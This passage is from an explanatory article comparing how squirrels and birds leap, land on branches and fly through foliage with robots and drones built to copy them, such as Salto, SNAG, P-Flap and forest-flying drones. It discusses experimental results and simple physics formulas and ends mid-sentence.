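The squirrels mostly used the wall to brake. At the one-metre distance, they lost about 0.6 metres per second of forward speed against it before landing on a level or low perch, and about 0.2 before landing on a high one. Squirrels that reached the wall faster slowed down more, losing a further 0.86 metres per second for each additional metre per second on arrival. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a correction made in mid-leap, but it may be partly a statistical effect. Speeds after the wall ranged from about three to seven metres per second, much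 as they had before it, and a value close to one would be expected in place of 0.86 if the two speeds were unrelated. The link between braking and perch height is better evidence that the squirrels were controlling their speed.

The wall also shows why affordances matter to engineers. A robot that planned its route using only the launch platform and the perch would never find this solution, however accurately it jumped.

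### Staying on top of the branch

In most landings, the squirrel comes down on top of the branch and stays there, ready to jump again. This is difficult because a squirrel can't wrap its feet around a branch as a monkey can. It presses its palms and toes against the surface and relies on friction.

In *Free-ranging squirrels perform stable, above-branch landings*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the landing forces. They mounted a birch rod two centimetres thick on a force sensor in a eucalyptus grove and trained four female fox squirrels to jump to it across gaps of 50, 75 and 100 centimetres. In all 60 recorded landings, the front feet touched first. At the longest gap, the force peaked after 22 milliseconds at 4.3 times the squirrel's weight, the hind feet touched down at 68 milliseconds, and the whole landing took about 230 milliseconds.

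The front legs did most of the work. They removed about 67% of the squirrel's speed before the hind feet touched down. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so if the front legs remove a fraction α of the speed, they remove

β = 1 − (1 − α)² = 2α − α²

of the energy. A squirrel left with a third of its speed has only a ninth of its energy left. Averaged over all the landings, the front legs handled about 88% of the energy, and this share did not change significantly with the size of the gap.

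The squirrel then has to balance. After landing, its body pivots around the branch like a weight on the end of a rod. It must rotate enough to swing up above the branch, but not so much that it goes over the other side. It tends to rotate too little if it comes in low and too much if it comes in high.

Changing leg length helps with both problems. If outside forces are small, the angular momentum m · r² · ω stays roughly constant, where m is the squirrel's mass, r is the distance from the branch to its centre of mass and ω is its rate of rotation. The squirrel rotates about 56% faster if it crouches, shortening r from 20 centimetres to 16, and more slowly if it keeps its legs extended. It can also twist the branch with its feet to pull itself up or brake.

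The measurements fitted this account. Squirrels that overshot pushed harder with their legs, which resists crouching, and applied a braking torque, while those that undershot pushed less hard and applied a torque that pulled them up.

It is less clear how much of this the squirrels actively controlled. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues put the sensorimotor delay of a one-kilogram animal at 31 milliseconds, and a fox squirrel is only a little lighter. At the longest gap the force usually peaked sooner than that, so the squirrel had no time to feel the branch and then choose how hard to push. Either it prepared the push in the air, where it could see that it was coming in high or low, or the mechanics of its body produced the difference, since a body arriving on a higher path loads the branch differently even if the animal does not adjust. Lee and colleagues had no evidence on whether the squirrels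 used muscles to add torque at the feet. They also studied only direct landings, not swings under and over the branch, so their results describe how squirrels handle small errors.

### Salto

The idea that Lee and colleagues tested came from Salto, a small one-legged hopping robot that dates from 2016. A motor winds up a spring to power its jumps. In 2020 its engineers got it to land and balance on flat ground. IEEE Spectrum's *Salto jumping robot masters pinpoint landings* reports that this reduced the standard deviation of its landings around a target from 9 centimetres to 1.6. With that precision, it was worth trying to land the robot on branches.

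In *Monopedal robot branch-to-branch leaping and landing inspired by squirrel balance control*, Yim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Salto a gripper for a foot and had it jump between two pipes. On flat ground, a robot can steady itself by shifting pressure between heel and toe or by taking a step. In *Yim's jumping robot inspired by squirrels' branch-to-branch leaping technique*, Parks (2025) explains that neither helps on a narrow beam. Robots often use a reaction wheel instead. When a motor spins the wheel one way, the body turns the other, as when a tightrope walker balances by wheeling both arms.

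Salto has a reaction wheel, and the engineers added the squirrel's method of crouching or standing tall. If Salto is about to topple forward over the pipe, it extends its leg and pushes hard. If it has landed too far back, it crouches. A squirrel applies braking torque through its feet, but Salto's gripper can hardly twist the pipe, so the wheel supplies the torque instead. Salto also lacks the squirrel's flexible spine, soft paws, and front legs that absorb the impact before the hind legs land.

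Yim and colleagues simulated simplified versions of the robot and the squirrel with and without leg control. Adding leg control to a conventional balance controller increased the range of angular momentum from which the robot could balance by 230%, and the squirrel's range by 470%. This is good evidence that the mechanism is worth copying, because only the use of the leg changed in each comparison.

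The physical robot did less well. Science News' *A hopping robot shows off its squirrel-like skills* reports that Salto caught the second pipe in 25 of 30 leaps. It balanced upright after two of those catches and swung over or under the pipe in the other 23. Squirrels also swing after a poor jump, so those 23 catches were not simply failures. But Salto missed the pipe in the other five leaps, while the squirrels in the first two experiments never fell. Yim told the magazine that Salto can't yet do what a squirrel can.

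Part of the shortfall comes from the robot's body. Xu, Yan and Yim (2024) point out in *Pinto*, a paper on a later robot, that Salto needs a soft spring to store enough energy for a high jump, but that a soft spring makes it harder to control the force at the foot quickly. The spring therefore makes it harder for Salto to balance after landing. Yim thinks a better gripper would also help, since it could squeeze the pipe as a squirrel's toes squeeze a branch.

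### What people did for the robots

Salto's task was also easier than a squirrel's in some ways. A squirrel has to find the perch by eye and judge the distance. The onboard sensors listed in Yim and colleagues' data measure only the robot's own motion and joint angles, so someone had to supply the pipe's position. Salto jumped straight from one pipe to another and never had to choose a launch point on a bending branch. Its engineers also used a model of the robot's physics to work out how it should balance, whereas a squirrel has no such model to start from and has to keep adjusting as it grows.

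Two more recent robots were built to do other things that squirrels do. Pinto weighs 450 grams, about as much as a grey squirrel, and jumps from the ground onto a tree trunk, where it hangs on with claws made of fish hooks. It has a stiffer spring than Salto and a latch that holds the spring back until it is loaded. With the latch, its jumps had only 11% more energy than those of a version without springs. Pinto hits the trunk at a height of about 27 centimetres and slides down to 22 before its claws catch. They often fail to catch, because Pinto follows a fixed sequence of movements in the air and can't adjust if the jump starts slightly wrong.

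*Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot* (Xu and Hawkes, 2026) describes a 290-gram robot that climbs a carpeted wall by jumping, leaving the surface completely each time. Xu and Hawkes believe it is the first robot to climb a vertical surface this way. It swings its rear leg like a tail to bring its front grippers back to the wall, and climbs at 0.375 metres per second, or nearly two body lengths per second.

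Xu and Hawkes designed the robot's body and its movements together. A computer generated combinations of limb lengths and weights, worked out the fastest jump for each, and used the best combinations to generate the next round. After 50 rounds, the best simulated design climbed about three times as fast as the best one from the first round. It had short outer limbs and most of its weight near the middle of the body.

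When the robot tried the computer's jump on the real wall, it caught the wall with its front grippers in only 12 of 30 attempts, and only once did it land with all its grippers attached, ready to jump again. The simulation had left out how the robot bounces and shakes on impact. Xu and Hawkes adjusted the movements by hand, giving up some speed and allowing the robot more time to settle. It then landed ready to jump again in 25 of 30 attempts.

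This is much the same correction that the squirrels made on the steel beam. In both cases, a movement that should have worked failed, and the error showed what to change. The squirrels made the correction themselves in five leaps, whereas two engineers had to make it for the robot. Even after the adjustment, the robot's motors only follow a fixed list of joint angles. It can't sense the wall or steer, and it tends to drift to one side on a flat wall. Xu and Hawkes propose adding motion and force sensors so that it can correct itself, and grippers that work on surfaces other than carpet.

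## Birds landing on branches, and drones that perch

A leaping squirrel can do little to slow down unless there is a wall to push off. A bird can brake with its wings, but it loses control of them if it brakes too hard. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ · ρ · V² · S · C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the airspeed and S is the wing area. C_L, the lift coefficient, depends on the shape of the wing and on the angle at which it meets the air. If a bird halves its speed, it needs four times the lift coefficient to produce the same lift, so it has to tilt its wings more steeply. Beyond a certain angle, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the bird loses lift and control. Pilots call this a stall.

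A bird landing on a branch has to lose most of its speed before it reaches the perch, whereas an aeroplane can touch down fast and slow down on a runway. The steep wing angles that brake hardest also cause a stall. Some small birds avoid this problem by hovering, but large birds don't have enough power to hover.

Large birds also hit the branch harder. *How ornithopters can perch autonomously on a branch* (Zufferey, Tormo-Barbero and colleagues, 2022) describes how the strength of a leg grows with the square of an animal's length, while its mass grows with the cube. If one bird is twice as long as another of the same shape, its legs can therefore cope with only about 70% of the landing speed. But it has eight times the weight on four times the wing area, so by the lift formula its slowest flying speed is about 40% higher.

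### The hawk's swoop

KleinHeerenbrink, France and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of avian perching manoeuvres*, studied how Harris's hawks, which weigh well over half a kilogram, land. They flew four captive-bred hawks between two perches, 1.25 metres high and 5, 7, 9 or 12 metres apart, in a hall with 20 motion-capture cameras. They recorded 1,585 complete flights and analysed all but nine outliers.

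Experienced hawks jumped forward into a dive with several powerful wingbeats instead of flying straight across. They reached their lowest point about 61% of the way to the perch, then glided upwards. At the last moment they pitched up until their bodies were almost vertical, with their wings spread and feet forward.

The climb turns speed into height. Without drag, a bird moving at speed v could coast up to a height of

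h = v² / 2g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. According to Wüest, Jeger and colleagues (2024), in *Agile perching maneuvers in birds and morphing-wing drones*, the hawks reached the perch with 14% of the kinetic energy they had at the lowest point. They had converted 32% into height and lost the other 54%. Since they landed at about 2.4 metres per second, they must have been flying at roughly 6.4 at the bottom of the swoop. That would be enough to coast up 2.1 metres, but they rose only about 0.7. Without drag, this climb would have slowed them only to 5.3 metres per second, and hitting the perch at that speed would be like falling onto it from 1.4 metres. At their actual landing speed, the fall would be about 30 centimetres. The hawks therefore depend mostly on drag to slow down, which brings back the danger of a stall.

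### What the hawks minimise

The swoop looks like a way to save time or energy. Diving builds speed quickly, and slow flight is so tiring that the hawks were usually panting by the end of a session. KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues tested both explanations with a simple model in which a bird dives with constant power and lift, then glides to the perch with no power and a different constant lift. They gave the model each hawk's measured mass, wingspan, wing area and average take-off speed, and calculated the drag from wind-tunnel measurements.

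The model bird also had to reach the perch at the real hawk's average landing speed. For a given power, it can do this only if it switches from diving to gliding at a point along a certain line. At one end of the line, the bird flaps briefly and then glides almost level for most of the way. At the other end, it flaps nearly all the way, and the deep swoops are in between.

The researchers fitted the power separately for each hawk, choosing the value that brought the line closest to the recorded switching points. The fitted values were between 19 and 23 watts per kilogram, well below what a hawk can produce. The fitting guarantees that the line passes fairly near the data, but the best point on the line depends on what the bird is trying to minimise, so the different explanations could still prove wrong.

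Neither minimising time nor minimising energy reproduced the hawks' deep swoops. The fastest flight had a long, shallow powered dive and a short glide, while the one that used the least energy had a short burst of flapping and a long glide, and both were nearly level. The researchers then minimised the distance flown with a lift coefficient above 4, their threshold for a stall, which produced deep swoops like the real ones. A 660-gram hawk in a level glide would cross that threshold at about 3.7 metres per second, well above its landing speed. The predicted points for switching from powered flight to gliding were off by an average of about half a percent of the distance between the perches, or six centimetres over 12 metres.

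The threshold of 4 was somewhat arbitrary, but lowering it to 3 moved the predicted point by at most 1.5% of the distance. The bigger reservation is that the researchers turned to stall distance after their first two explanations had failed, and they could not rule out some trade-off between time and energy. They also studied only four birds.

Wüest and colleagues tested the idea on a 695-gram drone with a propeller and feathered wings and tail that sweep and spread. They used a computer to search for flight paths that kept both the impact energy and the distance flown at steep wing angles small. The resulting path was a swoop with a final climb of 4.1 metres, compared with 4.2 for the hawks. When they minimised flight time or propulsion energy instead, the climb began only about three metres from the perch.

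They also repeated the search with the wings and tail unable to sweep. The climb then took 6.6 metres, and the drone arrived with 33% of its kinetic energy instead of 18%. Only the sweep changed between these two searches, so the result is good evidence that sweeping helps with braking. The physical drone later flew a path close to the hawks', but the experiment did not include gripping the perch. The simulated drone approached at 10 metres per second, much faster than a hawk. Even with its wings free to move, it would have been travelling at about 4.6 metres per second half a metre from the perch.

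### How the feet hold on

A bird has to time its approach well and then grip whatever it lands on. Roderick and colleagues, who filmed the parrotlets' slipping claws, tested three of these 30-gram birds on nine perches. Three were branches from different trees, three were birch dowels of different thicknesses, and three were dowels wrapped in foam, Teflon or sandpaper. The researchers split each perch lengthwise and mounted the halves on separate force sensors to measure how hard the birds squeezed.

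The birds approached all nine perches in much the same way. One theory is that birds control their landings by estimating the time to contact,

τ = s / v

where s is the distance left and v is the speed. Suppose a bird brakes steadily at a rate a so as to stop exactly at the perch, with t seconds to go. Then s is ½at² and v is at, so τ is t/2 and shrinks by half a second every second. If the bird doesn't brake at all, τ shrinks by a full second every second. For the parrotlets the figure was between 0.80, on the thinnest dowel, and 0.94, on foam. At a constant 0.80, a bird loses only 13% of its speed as it halves the remaining distance. The parrotlets were therefore flying into the perch at a controlled speed and letting their legs absorb the impact.

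Their feet also moved the same way for every perch until they touched it. The toes opened about 100 milliseconds before landing and began to close about 30 milliseconds before. After contact, the grip depended on the perch. The toes wrapped completely around the six-millimetre dowel but less than a quarter of the way around the 38-millimetre one. On surfaces that were hard to squeeze, the birds curled their claws further, dragging them along the surface until they caught.

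A soft toe pad's friction rises predictably as the bird squeezes harder. For the same squeeze, a claw can hold more than eight times as well as a pad, but only if it catches on a suitable bump. Using several claws at once makes the total grip less dependent on luck, and dragging them farther makes them more likely to catch. On most of the perches, the birds first gripped harder than necessary and then gradually relaxed.

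Roderick and colleagues concluded that engineers could design a robot's flight controller and gripper separately, and have the robot approach every kind of surface in the same way. Crandell and colleagues' study of diamond doves supports this, since the doves approached stiff and flexible perches at similar speeds. But Roderick's parrotlets were making practised flights of only half a metre. Pigeons slow down for an unfamiliar perch, so a robot may also need to approach more cautiously when it doesn't know what it is landing on.

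### A falcon's legs on a drone

William Roderick, who led the parrotlet study, went on to build a perching robot called SNAG with other engineers at Stanford. SNAG's legs resemble those of a peregrine falcon and attach to a quadrotor (Stanford University, 2021). The legs have 3D-printed parts for bones, and motors and fishing line for muscles and tendons (The Engineer, *Clawed robot mimics bird landing and perching*). When SNAG hits a branch, the legs convert the energy of the impact into grip, and a clutch engages in about 20 milliseconds. An accelerometer then detects the landing and starts a program that balances the robot.

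SNAG copies the parrotlets' quick, largely mechanical grip, but it doesn't face the hawk's problem of slowing down without stalling. A quadrotor can hover, so it can approach a branch from above as slowly as needed.

### Landing with flapping wings

Zufferey and colleagues worked on the harder case of a robot that has to keep moving to stay in the air. Their robot, P-Flap, flaps its wings like a bird, weighs 700 grams and has a wingspan of 1.5 metres. It had to land on a branch six centimetres thick, using a claw that could tolerate an error of just a few centimetres, but it could control its height in flight only to within 10 to 15 centimetres.

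The engineers compensated with a movable leg. A light sensor of the kind used in barcode scanners detects the branch from 1.5 metres away, and a motor swings the leg to line up the claw. The robot stops flapping 20 centimetres from the branch. When the branch presses a trigger in the claw, a spring snaps the claw shut within 25 milliseconds.

P-Flap landed on the branch in six of nine attempts and narrowly missed in the other three. It relied on a launcher that threw it into the air at four metres per second, a motion-capture system that tracked its position, and a black-painted wooden branch that the sensor could easily detect. P-Flap can't yet take off again because it can't build up enough speed from a standstill.

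The robot landed at 2.1 to 2.8 metres per second, about as fast as the hawks, but it did not swoop. It flew with its nose up at 30 degrees and slowed down gradually, which it could do because its wings were large for its weight. Before the engineers added the leg and claw, each square metre of wing carried 16 newtons, compared with 32 to 40 for the hawks. Even with these wings, the robot became too slow to steer when it pitched up beyond 40 degrees. A hawk delays that loss of control until the perch is within reach. Zufferey and colleagues expect that flight paths modelled on birds would make their robot's landings gentler and more reliable.

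### Finding a branch by touch

At TU Delft in the Netherlands, Anton Bredenbeck and Salua Hamaza built a drone that feels for its perch. It is a quadrotor with a three-fingered gripper on top, and each finger segment has a copper-foil sensor that detects only whether it is touching something. Touch is useful because the gripper can block the drone's cameras during the last part of a landing, according to IO+'s *TU Delft develops drone that behaves like a bird* (2026).

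The drone starts with a rough estimate of where the branch is and flies a figure of eight around it, opening and closing its hand. When a finger touches the branch, the drone moves closer and uses further contacts to work out which way the branch runs. It turns until all three fingers have stable contact, grips and switches off its motors. Springs keep the fingers closed, and the hand needs motors only to open them. If the grip fails, the drone backs away to a safe hover and tries again.

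The project page, *Robust Perching via Touch*, reports a success rate of over 95% in simulation, even when the drone's estimate of the branch was off by up to 60 centimetres or 50 degrees. A simulated version that flew straight to the estimated position without using touch did far worse with such errors. The physical drone succeeded in all 14 trials, on targets that included branches, beams and a traffic cone, though a drone with a 90% success rate would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. The sensors respond to conductive surfaces, so dry bark may be harder to detect than metal. To fly outdoors, the drone will also need to keep track of its own position, which the team has left for later work.

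The Delft drone's resemblance to a bird is fairly loose. Its hand resembles a human one, and unlike a parrotlet, it circles a branch to feel for it. But neither needs a perfect approach. The parrotlet corrects small errors with its feet within a fraction of a second, whereas the drone moves its whole body and can take longer because it can hover.

The robots also don't choose which branch to land on. *Where to Perch in a Tree* (2026) shows how much this choice depends on the drone's body. One shape-changing quadrotor lands on a branch from above, so it needs open space overhead and has to rely on a stored position once the branch is out of sensor range. Another drone hangs from a weighted cord that it wraps around the branch, and the cord needs room to swing without getting tangled. Vertical trunks are often easier to reach. *SLAP* (Di, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone that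 grips them with slap bands, which aren't modeled on birds and work like the toy bracelets that curl around a wrist.

### Do hawks learn faster than computers?

In its account of the hawk study, the University of Oxford claimed that hawks find an optimised way to land "over a handful of flights", while computers using reinforcement learning need "tens of hundreds of hours". It called this a "massive gap" between natural and artificial intelligence.

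The hawks learned quickly. Three of the four were juveniles, no more than six months old, that had previously flown only short distances. On their first few flights across the 12-metre gap, they flapped straight to the perch, but they soon began to swoop. KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues treated each bird's first 100 flights at this distance as practice and left them out of the main analysis, so their evidence that the swoop was close to optimal comes from birds that had already made at least 100 flights. That is still very little practice, roughly four minutes in the air at about two and a half seconds per flight.

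The figure for computers is harder to interpret because Oxford did not specify whether it meant hours of simulated flight or hours of computing. A thousand hours of simulated flight would be about 1.4 million flights of this length, but a thousand hours of computing could represent far more or far fewer, depending on the simulator and the hardware.

The young hawks also started with more skill than a reinforcement-learning policy that begins with random commands, which has to discover how to stay in the air, steer and brake as well as which path to take. The hawks could already fly and land, had done some fitness training, and had practised in the same hall with the perches eight metres apart. This earlier experience should count as training for the basic skills. It doesn't fully explain the new behaviour, since the birds changed how they crossed the longer gap within a few flights, but they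 were adapting a skill they already had, much as the squirrels did on the steel beam.

Some of the swoop may also be innate. KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues suggest that the hawks all arrived at similar paths because each bird learned to optimise the same thing, but an inborn tendency to swoop towards distant perches could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test between these explanations by fitting the hawks with small weights, which would change the best path, and seeing whether the birds adjusted.

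A fairer comparison would start with a drone that had already learned to fly and land over short distances. Engineers could then move the perch further away and count how many landings the drone needed before its flight path settled. A drone rewarded for speed or for saving energy would be learning a different task from the one the hawks seem to have solved, and KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues propose rewarding a short stall distance instead. To learn this in real flight, the drone would need to sense how close its wings were to stalling, which birds may do through their feathers and muscles.

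## Flying through dense foliage

To land on a branch inside a tree, a bird has to get through the surrounding twigs and leaves. It must choose a gap, steer towards it and fit through. Biologists have mostly studied these skills separately, using poles, curtains and tunnels instead of trees.

### Choosing a gap

Lin, Ros and Biewener, in *A bird's eye view of path planning*, tracked pigeons through an artificial forest of vertical poles. The birds did not adjust their course until they were about 1.5 metres from the first poles, and they slowed from about 6 metres per second to 3.5 once inside. This suggests that they dealt with gaps as they came up instead of planning a whole route. According to Altshuler and Srinivasan's summary of the full 2014 study, the pigeons tended to choose gaps that were as wide as possible and in line with where they wanted to go. Ros, Bhagavatula and colleagues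 (2017), in *Rules to fly by*, laid the poles horizontally and found that pigeons took the gaps closest to their current flight direction instead of the widest.

Pérez-Campanero Antolín and Taylor (2023), in *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons*, found that homing pigeons showed no clear preference for an unobstructed gap over one with an obstacle in front of it. They released the pigeons by hand in a long hall, where a black curtain left a gap of about 1.2 metres on each side. Two thick polystyrene columns, taped together, stood two metres in front of one gap, chosen at random. Only 53% of 105 flights went through the unobstructed gap, while 65% went through the right-hand gap. Some pigeons strongly preferred the right and a few the left, wherever the columns stood.

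The experiments' different designs probably explain much of the disagreement. Lin's pigeons flew through a series of gaps, and a poor choice could leave them with little room. In the curtain experiment, both gaps were up to twice as wide as a pigeon's wingspan, so the birds had little reason to prefer one. The columns also stood in front of the gap rather than in it, so they may no longer have been in the way of a bird that decided late. The effect of the columns fell just short of statistical significance, so the pigeons may have had a weak preference that the experiment was too small to detect. Their apparent handedness may also have been a memory of the route they took on their first flight.

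An experiment with five budgerigars shows how both results could be right. Bhagavatula, Claudianos and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Lateralization and Optimal Route Choice in Flying Budgerigars*, offered the birds two openings with a combined width of ten centimetres and moved the panel between them. They described each bird's choices with a curve of the form

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d − B)))

where d is the width of the left opening in millimetres and F is the share of flights that go through it. B is the width at which the bird chooses left and right equally often, and α sets how sharply its preference changes. An unbiased bird has a B of 50. For a bird called Saras, B was about 32 and α was 0.12. By this curve, Saras took the left opening 90% of the time when the two were equal, but only 7% of the time when the left one was a centimetre wide and the right one nine. Four of the five birds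 had a significant bias, two to each side, and all of them chose the wider opening when the difference was large.

Such a bias may be useful. Bhagavatula and colleagues suggest that an unbiased bird could hesitate between two equally good gaps, and that a flock with mixed biases would spread across both.

### Steering towards the gap

Pérez-Campanero Antolín and Taylor also asked what rule the pigeons used to steer. One candidate, pursuit, turns the bird in proportion to the angle between its flight direction and the line to the gap. Lin and colleagues had found that this described their pigeons well. A second rule responds to how fast that angle is changing. The third, proportional navigation, is the classic guidance law of homing missiles:

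γ̇(t) = k · λ̇(t − τ)

Here γ is the direction of flight and λ is the compass bearing of the gap from the bird. The dots mean rates of change, and τ is the delay between seeing and turning. If the bearing stays constant, the bird is already on course to reach the gap and doesn't turn. If the gap drifts to the left, the bird turns left k times as fast as the bearing changes.

The value of k determines the shape of the turn. At a steady speed, with small angles and no delay, the rate of turn varies with the remaining distance r as r^(k−2). The turn tightens as the bird gets closer if k is below 2, and straightens out if k is above 2. The pigeons' median value was 2.6, so the rate of turn falls by about a third each time the distance halves. The bird is then flying almost straight when it enters the gap, and can see what lies beyond. In theory, a k of 3 gets a bird to a fixed target with the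 least steering effort.

The researchers tested the three rules singly and in pairs, which gave six guidance laws. For each law, a computer started a simulated pigeon at a real bird's position and heading, gave it the bird's speed, and adjusted the law's constants until the simulated path matched the real one as closely as possible. They did this for the last second of 23 flights.

All six laws could fit the flights well when each flight had its own constants. Pairing two rules at least halved the error, but the constant for the added rule was positive on some flights and negative on others, which is a sign that it was fitting noise. When one set of constants had to fit all 23 flights, proportional navigation did significantly better than either of the other single rules, and adding a second rule did not significantly improve the fit. The flights were short and came from only ten birds, so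 the advantage over pursuit could disappear in a larger study. But the median k matches the one found for peregrine falcons attacking stationary targets, which hints that birds may steer towards gaps and prey in the same way.

The model aims at the midpoint of the gap, but it isn't clear how a pigeon would track a point in empty air. The real birds also passed, on average, 47 centimetres from the curtain and 80 from the wall, although a model aimed nearer the curtain fitted their paths less well.

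Harris's hawks seem to avoid obstacles and chase prey in different ways. Brighton, Kempton and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacle avoidance in aerial pursuit*, recorded hawks chasing a moving target past obstacles. The hawks continually adjusted their course to follow the target. When they came within a certain distance of an obstacle, they appeared to correct their course once, to pass about one wing length from its edge, and then went on following the target. One planned correction may be enough to avoid a tree because it doesn't move, whereas a hawk needs continuous feedback to follow prey that can dodge at any moment.

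### Optic flow on both sides

While it steers, a bird also has to keep clear of whatever it is passing, and optic flow can help with this too. An object at distance r and angle θ from the direction of travel moves across the view at

ω = v · sin θ / r

where v is the animal's speed. A bird flying at five metres per second sees a wall one metre to its side pass at about 290 degrees per second, and a wall two metres away at half that rate. One measurement of flow can't give the distance unless the animal knows its speed. Comparing the two sides avoids this problem, because the speed is the same for both. In a corridor with similar walls, an animal that keeps the flow equal on both sides flies down the middle.

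When experimenters move the pattern on one wall of a tunnel, honeybees shift away from the wall with the faster optic flow. They also fly closer to a wall with horizontal stripes, which produce little or no flow because they run parallel to the flight path. Altshuler and Srinivasan report that budgerigars respond to stationary stripes in the same way. In a tunnel that gradually narrows, however, bees slow down continuously, while budgerigars switch between two speeds, about ten metres per second in the wide part and five in the narrow part. The faster speed is close to the one at which a budgerigar uses the least energy.

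Hummingbirds don't balance flow in this way. When the patterns on a tunnel's two walls moved in opposite directions, hummingbirds stayed in the middle, whereas a bee would have drifted to one side. Other experiments suggest that the birds instead balance how quickly features on each wall grow taller in their view.

Zebra finches showed no sign of balancing flow at the entrance to a tunnel. In *Brightness cues affect gap negotiation behaviours in zebra finches flying between perches*, Borsier, Sanders and Taylor (2024) filmed 419 flights into a tunnel 33 centimetres wide. The finches usually cut the corner on the side they came from, passing about one wing length from the edge, much as the hawks did. They may have moved to the middle once inside, where the researchers did not track their position. When one side of the space beyond was brighter, the finches were seven times as likely to fly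 to that side. This could help them in woodland, where a bright patch often marks a clear way through.

Lewin and Portugal (2026), in *Avian vision*, explain that pigeons can turn their eyes by about 15 degrees, but move them by only about one degree when flying low among obstacles. Keeping the eyes still preserves the pattern of flow, and the birds redirect their gaze by turning their heads. On longer, higher flights, their eyes drift slowly to follow the horizon, and just before landing both eyes turn inwards towards the perch. In UBC's *How camera-equipped homing pigeons could improve robotic vision in flight* (2026), the biologist Anthony Lapsansky contrasts these movements with the rigid cameras on many drones and suggests that engineers could learn from them. Moving cameras in similar ways may help drones to navigate or land, but pigeons flying among obstacles keep their eyes almost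 as still as a rigidly mounted camera.

### Fitting through

A bird can make itself narrower by moving its wings, but it loses lift when it stops flapping. In *Pigeons trade efficiency for stability in response to level of challenge*, Williams and Biewener (2015) studied this trade-off in four pigeons with an average wingspan of 64 centimetres. The birds flew through a row of poles with gaps of 13 to 26 centimetres.

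The birds used two postures to get through gaps. In one, they paused their wings at the top of the upstroke, ready to flap again as soon as they were through. In the other, they folded their wings against the body and lost an average of 17 centimetres more height. They nearly always used the paused posture at the widest gaps, and folded their wings in more than 60% of flights through the narrowest.

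Williams and Biewener think that folding the wings helps a pigeon when a wing hits something. In their rigid-body model, the same knock to the outer wing made a bird in the paused posture start to rotate about 20% faster than a folded one. Folding did not make the birds narrower, as they were 18 centimetres wide on average when folded and 16 in the paused posture. Wings touched poles in 11% of flights, and contact stopped the bird in only 1.8%. The pigeons therefore seem to fold their wings to prepare for collisions that they may not be able to avoid.

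The budgerigar in *Flying through gaps* also swept its wings back for the narrowest openings, sometimes with only six millimetres to spare on each side. It slowed from 3.6 metres per second in an open doorway to 1.9 at a seven-centimetre gap. It bumped the edge in five of 139 flights and flew on each time, though the panels were light foam hanging from strings. Vo and colleagues, however, found that their budgerigars approached at much the same speed whatever the width of the opening. The birds also flew higher before an opening that required them to close their wings, possibly to allow for the height they would lose.

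Because hummingbirds can hover, they can also go through narrow gaps sideways. When Marc Badger and other biologists at Berkeley gave them openings narrower than their wingspan, the birds often did this, reaching one wing ahead and trailing the other as they kept flapping. As they became familiar with an opening, they tended to switch to a faster method, sweeping their wings back and shooting through. At the smallest openings, about half a wingspan wide, they swept their wings back from the start.

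### Drones in real forests

*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that a drone trained only in simulation could fly through real forests at up to about ten metres per second. During training, an expert program with full access to the simulated surroundings computed safe paths. A neural network then learned to imitate these paths from imperfect depth images like those from a drone's camera. The drone did all its computing on board and had no map of the forest.

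Several newer systems also fly through unfamiliar forests. The drone in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged seven metres per second over more than 35 metres of forest. *Neural-Primitive* (2026) describes a 30-centimetre drone that flew through woodland with about one tree per six square metres, each surrounded by tilted stakes. In a denser forest with thick foliage, it flew through a passage less than 80 centimetres wide. Its onboard computer planned a path in less than four milliseconds on average. The drone in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reached about five metres per second in fairly open areas and slowed itself to about three in the densest ones, as budgerigars do in a narrow tunnel.

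These speeds match or exceed those of the pigeons in the laboratory, which averaged four metres per second through the clear gap in the curtain. But a drone's speed means little unless we also know how dense the forest was and how often the drone crashed. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 earlier studies, only four of which gave a success rate for flights in a real forest. The fastest drone on the list, built by Ren and colleagues, completed all eight of its flights and reached 12.5 metres per second, but mostly over open ground and between widely spaced trees. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

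Karhunen and colleagues then tested a lidar drone running published software in two spruce forests near Helsinki with many low, dry branches. The medium forest had about one tree per 10 square metres, and the difficult forest had about one per 4.5 square metres. Each flight had to cover 60 metres. At a target speed of one metre per second, the drone succeeded in 10 of 15 flights in the medium forest and 6 of 15 in the difficult one.

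One of the drone's problems was that it repeatedly recalculated the shortest path, and the new path often started in a completely different direction from the old one. On one flight, it spent about six minutes among a dense group of trees. The engineers changed the software to favour paths close to the previous one, and the improved drone succeeded in all 15 flights in the difficult forest. They also fixed an error that had been shutting down the motors, so the improvement can't all be credited to the change in route planning. The drone's repeated changes of direction are much like the hesitation that Bhagavatula and colleagues thought a side bias might prevent in birds.

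At a target speed of two metres per second, the improved drone succeeded in 12 of 15 flights in the medium forest, but only 5 of 15 in the difficult one. There were also more dry leaves on the ground during the faster flights in the difficult forest, and the propellers often blew them into the air. Leaves caused five of the ten failures there. The drone still failed five times for other reasons, compared with no failures at the lower speed.

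Prediction may help drones fly faster. *FlowPilot* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how the surrounding obstacles will appear over the next stretch of flight while it chooses what to do. In simulated forests, a version without these predictions failed every flight at nine metres per second. The full system outperformed other planners that used depth images by the most at high speed and in dense clutter, which fits LeCun's argument for world models. But a lidar planner stayed close to 100% success at up to ten metres per second, so a better sensor can help at least as much as better prediction.

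### Why a racetrack is easier to fly than a thicket

Autonomous drones have also beaten the best human pilots in races. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions using an onboard camera and computer. In April 2025, a drone from TU Delft, flying at up to 95.8 kilometres per hour, beat human champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi.

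Racing at this speed takes extraordinary control, but the drone knows where the gates are before it starts. It can practise the same course many thousands of times in simulation, and during the race its camera mainly has to tell it where it is on that course. In a thicket, a drone has to discover the obstacles as it flies. If it must be able to stop before hitting something that it first detects at distance D, its speed v has to satisfy

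v · t + v² / 2a ≤ D

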